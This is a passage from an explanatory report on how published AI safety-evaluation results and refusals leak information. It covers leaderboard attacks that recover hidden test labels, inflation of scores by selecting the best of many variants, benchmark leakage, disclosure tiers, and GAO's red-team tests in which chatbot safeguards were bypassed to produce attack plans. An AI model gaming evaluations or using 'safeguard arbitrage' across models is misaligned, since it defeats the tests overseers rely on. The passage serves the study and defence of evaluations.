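and L is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. If L is 2 bits and ε is 0.1, the system answers one question in 20. Its average usefulness to ordinary users falls in the same proportion, to 5%. The leakage from separate questions can add up, so to keep the total for 20 questions at 0.1 bits, the system would have to answer only one question in 400.

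The empty messages leak nothing because chance alone decides when the system sends them. If it sent them only when an answer was sensitive, they would be as revealing as the refusal in the salary example. The guarantee also limits only the average leak, so an attacker can still learn the full two bits when the system answers.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an honest user can learn from any system that meets their standard. The limit is ε plus two other amounts. The first is whatever the user wants to know that someone with the attacker's knowledge would still lack. The second is information that makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. A user with unrelated questions therefore need not lose much, but a toxicologist who wants to know the same things as a poisoner can learn little more than the poisoner can.

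The trade-off is convincing as theory, but no developer could apply the formula directly, because to calculate L they would have to consider every possible question and what every attacker already believes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that checking combinations of questions gets increasingly difficult. Their definition is more useful for comparing systems on a fixed set of forbidden questions, where a tester can measure p₀ and p₁.

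### When silence counts as bad news

People draw conclusions from a refusal to answer a question, and also when a company doesn't publish something it could have. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled but can't lie about its contents. Grossman argues that buyers should assume an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". For the same reason, buyers should take a label that promises "at least six" to mean exactly six.

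Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average, 50. A seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling the box. Buyers realise this and lower their estimate for unlabelled boxes to 25, so a seller with more than 25 labels the box too. The estimate keeps halving until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it. Economists call this unravelling.

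Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full facts would give. But the buyer's estimates must be right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had revealed everything. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

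The result depends on strong assumptions. The seller can't lie, because buyers can check every claim. Neither disclosing nor checking costs anything. Buyers know that the seller has the information, and they reason correctly about the seller's motives. Milgrom points out that in his model the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

If buyers aren't sure that the seller has the information, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who doesn't know. Suppose half of all sellers haven't counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. A seller who has counted then stays silent with fewer than about 41 apples, and buyers value an unlabelled box at about 41. They can't treat silence as proof of an empty box, because many silent sellers haven't counted.

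The cost of labelling has a similar effect. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, a seller with fewer than 20 apples earns more by leaving it unlabelled. Buyers then estimate that an unlabelled box holds 10 apples, even if it holds 19.

Unravelling is also incomplete when buyers can take in only a few facts. In Milgrom's example, the buyer can absorb only k of the facts, so the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A safety report that presents the ten best of a hundred results would leave its readers in the same position.

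Senders with good news sometimes keep it private. Harbaugh and To (2005) study cases in which the audience has some information of its own about the sender. Among senders with good news, the weakest gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the sender look weak. Those whom the audience already rates highly may therefore say nothing. Harbaugh and To tested the idea by studying when university staff call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. They conclude that senders with good news can benefit if someone else discloses it or a rule requires them to.

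Grossman's and Milgrom's assumptions often don't hold for AI developers. If a developer publishes no result for a safety test, it may never have run the test, or the result may have been bad. It may also have a good result that it can't prove without showing attackers how its safeguards work, which discourages disclosure just as the expensive label does. Customers who assume every missing result is bad will sometimes be wrong.

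A requirement to list every test, with or without its result, would rule out the first explanation. It would also make missing results more informative to both customers and attackers. If a developer usually publishes its results and withholds only alarming ones, a listed test with no result shows attackers which danger to look into.

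## What published test scores reveal about hidden test sets

A developer that publishes its results may have raised them without making its model better or safer. One way is to use the grader as an oracle, learning the answers to a hidden test set from earlier scores. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this for prediction contests such as those on Kaggle, where contestants receive test items without the correct labels, submit predictions and see their score on a public leaderboard.

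### Voting on random answers

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject. The contestant can submit guesses, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. Each resubmission reveals one correct answer, so 400 of them bring the score to about 55%. This works only if the published scores are precise enough to show a change of 0.025 percentage points, the effect of a single answer.

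*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gains more from those 400 submissions and still works when scores are rounded. The attacker submits k sets of random answers and keeps the sets that score at least 50%. For each question, the attacker then picks the answer that most of the kept sets give.

This works because luck has made each kept set slightly better than chance. With n questions, the score of a random set has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The sets above 50% beat it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 0.4/√n. On any one question, each of the roughly k/2 kept sets is therefore right with probability ½ + 0.4/√n. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by 0.4k/√n on average, while chance typically shifts this lead by about 0.7√k in either direction. The probability that the majority is right is then

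Φ(0.56√(k/n)) ≈ ½ + 0.22√(k/n)

where Φ again converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The constants come from the bell-curve approximation. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n) with probability two-thirds.

With n = 4,000 questions and k = 400 random answer sets, the kept sets score 50.6% on average. On each question the right answer leads by about 2.5 votes out of 200, and chance typically shifts that lead by about 14 votes, so the majority vote is right 57% of the time. Submitting the highest-scoring of the 400 random sets would give only about 52%. Doubling the gain over 50% takes four times as many submissions, so 1,600 would give 64%.

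The attacker uses only whether each score reached 50%, so rounding is a weak defence. The proof still holds if scores are off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels used to compute them. With 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points, and Kaggle rounded much more finely, to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, while the same answers stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

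### Labels from a single number

Many contests ask for probabilities and grade them by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant assigned to the correct label. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed that a contestant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels produces a different score.

His smallest example has two images, each of which belongs to class A, B or C. For the first image the contestant gives A a probability of e⁻², B a probability of e⁻¹, and C the rest. For the second image the probabilities of A and B are e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴. The nine possible scores are:

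| | Second image is A | Second image is B | Second image is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First image is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First image is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A score of 3.00 can only mean that the first image is A and the second is B.

Decimal places matter because the number of possible label combinations grows much faster than the range of possible scores. Four images have 81 combinations and six have 729. In one of Whitehill's four-image examples, two different sets of labels gave scores of 1.18479 and 1.18488, which would look identical on a leaderboard that rounded to three places. For batches of six images, the best probabilities he found kept all 729 scores at least 0.0015 apart. But in a test of 512 images, six images contribute only 6/512 of the published score, which shrinks that gap to about 0.00002. A leaderboard would have to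 publish at least five decimal places to show such a difference.

Whitehill tried the attack in a 2017 Kaggle contest to choose treatments from cervical scans. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported the log-loss on all 512 test images. After 98 submissions he had every label and a perfect score, which put him fourth of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard without training a classifier. Kaggle intended that stage mainly as feedback and based the final ranking on a larger test set. Whitehill fell to 225th in the final ranking but still beat most contestants, because the 512 images made up a quarter of the larger set.

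*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that with unlimited precision, a single log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set of any size. It also gives attacks that succeed with limited precision or with noise added to the scores.

### Announcing only real improvements

The simplest remedy, which caught Whitehill, is to base the final result on questions that no earlier score depended on. But an organiser can do this only once with each set of questions, and the public leaderboard stays unreliable in the meantime.

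Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the organiser announces. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a margin η, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. The attack with random answers soon stalls, because each success raises the score that the next submission has to beat.

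They prove that, with high probability, the announced best score stays within a constant multiple of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true one, whatever strategy the contestant follows. Under an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow as √(k/n). An increase from 400 to 1,600 submissions would double that error, but would raise the Ladder's bound by only about 3% on a test with 4,000 questions. The Ladder also costs honest contestants little. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed.

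The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would require about a million test items, although the Ladder may do better in practice than the proof guarantees. It also notes that contestants can defeat the rule by opening a new account for each submission. Even the announced improvements leak information. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that adds one feature at a time to a prediction and keeps whichever feature caused the last announced jump. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents another successful attack and finds that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralises it. With 4,000 questions, the standard deviation is nearly five percentage points, enough to hide many real differences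 between contestants.

### The reusable holdout

Repeated scoring on a hidden test set can mislead even an honest analyst. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated one with 10,000 training records and 10,000 hidden records. Each record had 10,000 features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst selected 500 features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the hidden records because the analyst had already used those records to choose the features.

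Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the hidden records. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, it calculates the answer on both the training set and the hidden set. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst could have calculated that answer alone, and so learns only that the hidden-set answer is close to it. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the hidden-set answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

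The noise gives the hidden records differential privacy, so the analyst can't tailor a classifier to any one of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m queries are within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times, provided that the number of hidden records is at least of order

B · ln(m/β) / τ²

For large B, a version of the bound grows roughly with √B instead. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of queries, so an analyst can make a huge number of queries as long as few of them overfit.

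This formula leaves out very large constants. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, an accuracy of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 70 million hidden records. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend those settings for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout gave estimates in their simulation that were valid to within four percentage points. But a safety evaluator with a few thousand questions could not claim the proven guarantee and would have to rely on this kind of experimental evidence.

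### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer is unlikely to use the random-answer attack on a safety test. The evaluator usually runs the model and grades its answers, so the developer can't submit hundreds of arbitrary answer patterns. But the developer can submit several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models. The organisers let some companies test variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but found none from academic laboratories.

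The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap between the identical copies is well within chance, and a company that can discard the lower score can rank higher through luck. When the versions differ, part of the gain is real because the developer is also picking a better model. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

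Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, but selecting the best of many variants could inflate a safety score too. Suppose 27 variants each have a true refusal rate of 90% on harmful requests, and an evaluator tests each with 200 prompts. If their mistakes are independent, the best variant will score about 94% on average. Publishing only that score would put the failure rate at 6%, when the true rate is 10%. Singh and colleagues propose that organisers publish every score permanently and let each company test at most three variants at a time. The first rule matters more for safety tests, because readers can correct for the selection if they know how many variants a developer tried.

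Private testing also gives a developer questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

### When the questions leak

Kaggle contestants already had the questions and lacked only the labels. With AI models, the questions themselves are often secret, but an evaluator that tests a model through its developer's servers has to send them there. The developer could log every question and later train on it, as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, whereas a person who takes a secret exam remembers only part of it.

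So far evaluators have relied mostly on developers' promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a commitment by developers not to store or analyse material from outside tests without the evaluators' permission. It also reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators access with settings that prevent the company from retaining the content. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a technical alternative in which secure hardware hides the questions from Google and the model from the evaluator.

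Developers train models on text from the web, so a model can learn public test questions without anyone intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When leaked questions earned no credit, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed. A developer that builds on another developer's base model can therefore inherit an inflated score. Models may also learn to recognise a test from public text that describes it. The show notes to *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) list an Anthropic investigation into such recognition on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online.

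OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped this widely used public test of software engineering because of flawed test cases and leaks into training data. OpenAI tracks such abilities partly under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so the problem affects safety decisions as well as marketing. Leaked answers to a capability test make a model look more capable than it is, which could trigger safeguards too early. It is more dangerous for prompts from a refusal test to leak, because the model then looks safer than it is.

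### Keeping safety questions private

Some evaluators now withhold their questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 safety benchmarks, including tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Questions about biological weapons may also be hazardous in themselves. By December 2026, Gray Swan had published its methods, along with reports on 78 models.

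MLCommons, an industry consortium, divides its AILuminate safety benchmark into 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, both sets come from the same pool, and the public set provides transparency while the private set prevents gaming. Scores on the two sets can also be compared, much as in Thresholdout. If a model does far better on the public prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public ones. This comparison misses a developer that has used the public prompts to learn the style of the whole pool, because scores on both sets would rise together.

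Developers can get more feedback from an online practice test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private grading system as the official test, and developers may not publish the results under the MLCommons name. A company therefore can't use that name to advertise its luckiest practice run, but it can still try many variants and enter the best one in the official test. Scores on the prompts left out of the practice test would reveal part of the resulting score inflation.

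Other evaluators accept the risk of using public questions. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one of its own. Anyone can examine the public ones, including developers who want to prepare for them.

Truong and colleagues point out that if a test's design is secret as well as its questions, outsiders can't tell whether it measures what its name suggests, find out why a model failed, or look for bias. They also have to trust the organisation that runs the test, which may sell the companies it ranks consulting or access. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but making the design public, so that the evaluator discloses what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as an example to follow. Its publisher keeps current questions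 secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

This compromise would protect the questions and still let outsiders debate a test's purpose, but they could not find badly worded prompts or wrong answers in the key. OpenAI's complaint about SWE-bench Verified included such faults, which anyone could check because the test was public. Someone independent needs to read the questions in a private safety test, because a public description of its design can't show whether each question works.

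## What dangerous-capability results tell an attacker

A developer that keeps its test questions secret still has to decide how much to publish about the results. The decision is hardest for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Governments and outside scientists need the results to judge whether a release is safe, but model reports are public, so attackers can read them too.

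### What each part of a report offers

At the least, a report can show that a harmful use is feasible. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises what three developers had said about their models by mid-2026. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known types of biological weapon. It judged the model to be below the next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new types of weapon. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro above its alert threshold but below its critical level. Someone who assumed that chatbots know nothing useful about weapons would learn otherwise from any of these statements.

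Results can also discourage an attacker. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant help overall with virology-related laboratory work. The trial was weak evidence because many people in both groups failed to finish.

If several developers publish comparable results, an attacker can choose between their models. And if a report gives results both with and without safeguards, the gap between them shows what an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards. Suppose a model correctly answers a share u₀ of hazardous questions without safeguards and a share u₁ with them, and an attacker gets past the safeguards with probability q. The attacker can then expect correct answers to a share

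u₁ + q(u₀ − u₁)

In a hypothetical example, model A answers 70% of the questions correctly without safeguards and 10% with them. Attackers get past the safeguards 5% of the time, so they can expect correct answers to 13% of the questions. Model B is less capable and answers only 50% without safeguards, but anyone can download it and remove them, so an attacker gets the full 50%. An attacker can learn from the 60-point gap in A's report how much a bypass would be worth, but not how to find one.

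Information about where safeguards fail is more dangerous because it raises q. If a report revealed a topic on which A's filter never works, an attacker interested in that topic could expect correct answers to 70% of the questions instead of 13%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The information may be directly usable, like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Bostrom also described attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing notice to a possibility that is already known. An attacker has many ways to do harm and limited time to examine them, so it helps to know which ones worry experts. A "High" rating for biology narrows the search, even though it contains no instructions. Bostrom added that clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who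 notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* turns these ideas into publishing rules for tests of biological abilities. The Forum is an industry body, and the rules reflect early thinking among its member companies, whose own reports the rules would govern. Their general principle is that information should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard.

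The first tier, for the public, includes the research question, the general method, the study's limitations and the main findings. For example, a developer might report that its model answered 60% of a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, along with human experts' results on the same questions. It might also rate the risk as medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would print one sample question but leave out hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

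The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. They could see the full threat model (how someone might cause the harm), detailed methods, and the techniques evaluators used to get the best performance from the model. The experts disagreed about whether to restrict those techniques, and many wanted them to be public. The Forum suggests that a developer could publish a rough measure of this effort, such as the hours its evaluators spent.

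The third tier is private. If evaluators find a way to make a particular model output hazardous information, they should tell only those who need to act on it, such as the developer or a national security agency. They can share the finding more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This tier also covers private test sets and any special training data that made the model better at biology.

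### When a gap reveals the result

For eight of the 18 items on the Frontier Model Forum's list, the right disclosure tier can depend on the result. For instance, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not if one has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. They may also choose not to disclose which branch of biology they tested. When a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous.

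Each exception is reasonable, but a reader who knows the rule can apply it in reverse. Suppose a developer tests five branches of biology and usually publishes a sample question and an analysis for each. In its next report, it does this for four of them and states only that it also tested virology. The reader can infer that the virology result was probably alarming, much as the refusals in the salary example revealed a salary. If the reader is sure of this inference and had no idea beforehand which branch to suspect, they gain log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, of information. The overall risk level would not have revealed which branch it was.

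How much a reader can infer from a missing result depends on how often developers leave out harmless results too. The formula for Glomar responses applies here, with g as the share of harmless results that go unpublished. Suppose 10% of results are alarming and developers never publish those. A missing result then has a 69% chance of being alarming if developers also omit 5% of the harmless ones, and an 18% chance if they omit half of them.

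In practice, developers often publish so few safety results that a missing one reveals almost nothing. One review of 857 Chinese model releases found a published safety result for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Under the same assumptions, the developers left out 96% of their harmless results, so a missing result has a 10.4% chance of being alarming, barely above the 10% that a reader would have assumed anyway. Many of these developers may have run no tests, which would make a missing result even less informative. Attackers, customers and governments all learn little from it.

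Gaps will therefore become more revealing as more developers publish. A developer can prevent this by deciding what to withhold before it runs the tests, which is a version of uniform refusal. For example, it could never print sample questions about virology, whatever the result. The same approach can work for vulnerabilities if every report states that evaluators send any they find to the developer privately, including reports on models where they found none.

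### The case for more detail

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that model reports reveal too little for outsiders to check their conclusions. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Some reports say that a model scored above the human average but not how expert the humans were, and others give no human comparison. When a score is low, readers may not be able to tell whether the model lacked the ability, the evaluators didn't try hard enough to bring it out, or the safeguards blocked the answers. Developers also alter published tests. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve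 a test, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless the developer documents the changes well.

Developers also sometimes report only the results they obtained with safeguards in place, publishing u₁ from the formula above but not u₀. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguards. STREAM asks developers to state which safeguards were active during each test and to give results under alternative conditions. The Forum also wants risk levels from before and after safeguards to be public, so both sides accept that readers should see at least a rough version of the difference. This seems right, because the difference is of little use to an attacker who can't get past the safeguards, while a government needs it to prepare in case someone does. Publishing it matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers often can't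 reverse a release.

On other points the two sets of recommendations differ more.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | The report explains which threat model the test is relevant to |
| Sample question | One, without hazardous details | One, with the model's response |
| Techniques for getting the best performance | Trusted networks, though a rough measure of effort may be public | The report describes them in sufficient detail |
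| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No specific rule | The report states them, and whether the developer fixed them in advance |
| Disagreements over what the results mean | No specific rule | The report describes any notable ones |

Concern about attackers is no reason to leave out the last two items. An attacker would learn almost nothing from them about how to cause harm, and they would help other readers a great deal in judging how far to trust the developer.

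That concern can also shield a weak test from criticism, because outsiders can't check a test whose design is secret, as Truong and colleagues pointed out. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They object in particular to assessments that rely on the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. One case may not settle the matter, but critics can only challenge such an assumption if the developer discloses that its conclusion depends on it.

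McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck for five years obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. McCaslin and colleagues agree that some details of AI tests are too dangerous to publish, but want the developer to give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and to print a statement from that body in the report. Readers would then have to trust the independent body, but would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

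STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for describing a poor test well, although readers of the report could then see that the test was poor.

### Public rankings of refusals

Outside organisations also publish results, and they can compare models from competing developers on the same questions. BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues built at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how often models refuse biological questions. Specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 of its prompts. A model should refuse 249 when ordinary users ask them, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics, and a model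 should always answer them.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to nearly all, depending on the model. Every tested model with downloadable weights refused less than half. Even the most restrictive model answered 75% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio updates the scores in an online tracker but shares the prompts only with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request them.

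The withheld prompts would help an attacker less than the published scores, which show which models refuse least. The Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but a ranking inevitably does. Marshall and colleagues worry about "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone collects answers from several models that refuse different things. If two models each refuse 90% of dangerous questions, and their refusals are independent, both refuse only 81% of the questions. With five such models, the share refused by all of them falls to 59%. Actual refusals overlap, so the drop is smaller, but it grows when each model answers questions the others refuse. SecureBio found large gaps on particular topics and argues that its detailed categories help developers fix them.

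The tracker also records how safeguards change. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google introduced new checks, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious. A live tracker remains useful after a printed ranking would be out of date, but attackers can also use it to learn when a safeguard has weakened.

Artificial Analysis publishes a broader ranking, which covered 56 models at its launch in December 2026. Its safety index combines each model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. One chart plots refusal rate against intelligence. Customers can use it to find capable models that are safe, but attackers can also use it to find capable models that are permissive.

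Artificial Analysis tests downloadable models without the separate safety classifiers that a hosting company might add, in order to imitate a motivated attacker. This reveals little that attackers don't know, since anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out. But it is useful to buyers and officials, who might otherwise count on those classifiers. SecureBio similarly concludes from its own ranking that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can download a capable model that rarely refuses. It estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of downloadable ones in capability.

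An attacker could learn much of this by asking each model directly, at the risk of losing accounts on the closed ones. The rankings save that effort, but a refusal rate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would answer the one the attacker cares about, or whether its answer would be correct.

Developers can use the same test in their own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running all 542 BioTIER prompts and having three AI models vote on whether each response was a refusal. A response that offers only general background or a safer alternative counts as a refusal. The prompts are divided by whether the model should refuse or answer. This matters because a model that refused everything would get 398 of the 542 right, or 73%. The report explains the scoring without showing any dangerous prompts.

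### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and policy for the US Congress, tried to obtain attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards of all four reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

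GAO named the four products but labelled their results A to D in random order. Four names can be matched to four letters in 24 ways, so readers would need log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits, of information to undo the labels. That information would help an attacker little, since every product failed. The labels do more to stop readers from ranking the companies. Such a ranking would have meant little because GAO tested each product only once and didn't give them all the same task, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports.

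Removing details from the plans protects the public more directly. GAO printed a timeline from one bombing plan with passages blacked out, and described targets in general terms, such as a convention center in a major city. ABC News reports that GAO withheld specific results and model information to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with the companies on request.

The delay before publication also helped. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November, about seven months after the tests began, and all four companies said they had strengthened their models and safeguards in the meantime. But GAO did not wait for proof that the specific weaknesses were gone, and the report's main message is still that determined users can get past leading products' safeguards.

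Under the Forum's rules for biology tests, a finding that some model is exploitable belongs in the second tier, even if it identifies neither the model nor the method. GAO published such a finding about four named products. It had a good reason to do so, because members of Congress can't respond in public to a problem that only trusted experts may discuss. The extra risk was probably small. GAO says that the information in the plans wasn't new, and that the chatbots helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. The report is therefore mainly an attention hazard, since it contains no usable plan but draws attention to a faster way to make one.

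### Access for approved readers

Some researchers publish their conclusions but release the hazardous data only to people they have checked. One example involves companies that make DNA to order, which screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design altered versions of dangerous proteins on computers, without making any of them. Some screening programs missed many of the altered versions. The researchers told the programs' makers, who improved the programs before the paper appeared. On average, the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

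Anyone can read the paper, but an attacker could learn from its data and code which designs still get through. The researchers therefore sorted this material into tiers by hazard and placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement allows material to be released more widely if it becomes less hazardous.

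This avoids the revealing gap, because the paper states that it withholds data and explains how to apply for them. Outsiders who qualify can still check the work. The protection depends on the committee's judgement and on every recipient keeping the files safe, since nobody can recall a leaked copy.

### Whether attackers use these reports

There is very little evidence that any attacker has used a dangerous-capability report. The Frontier Model Forum says that reporting "may" increase the risks that the tests are meant to measure, but gives no example. McCaslin and colleagues repeat the warning, citing only the Forum.

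Attackers have used AI itself. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used it to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to get its help building missiles. It doesn't link any of them to a published evaluation, and people who already use a chatbot have little need for a report to learn that it might be useful.

The best evidence for attention hazards is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, which the journalist Alan Cullison quoted in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (The Atlantic, 2004). Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy these were to make. Public warnings can therefore give an attacker an idea. But the memo concerns warnings about a whole class of weapons, so it doesn't show what an attacker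 would gain from a benchmark score or a description of a test's method.

A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence here than it would be for a filter. Someone who probes a filter leaves queries in the operator's logs, whereas a developer can't tell why a person downloaded its report or what they did afterwards.

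## The December 2026 cryptography warning

There is little evidence that attackers search model reports for clues, but in December 2026 security experts publicly searched a government warning about encryption in this way. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to replace their cryptography sooner than planned, because AI companies had made discoveries that affected the security of some methods in use. The NSA did not name the methods or the companies. The same day, a cryptographer identified the methods likely to be affected, largely from the agency's advice to operators.

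### RSA, elliptic curves and their replacements

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a company sign its software so customers can check where it came from. RSA, the system Bleichenbacher attacked, dates from the late 1970s. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who could factor that product could work out the private key.

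Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point

Q = kG

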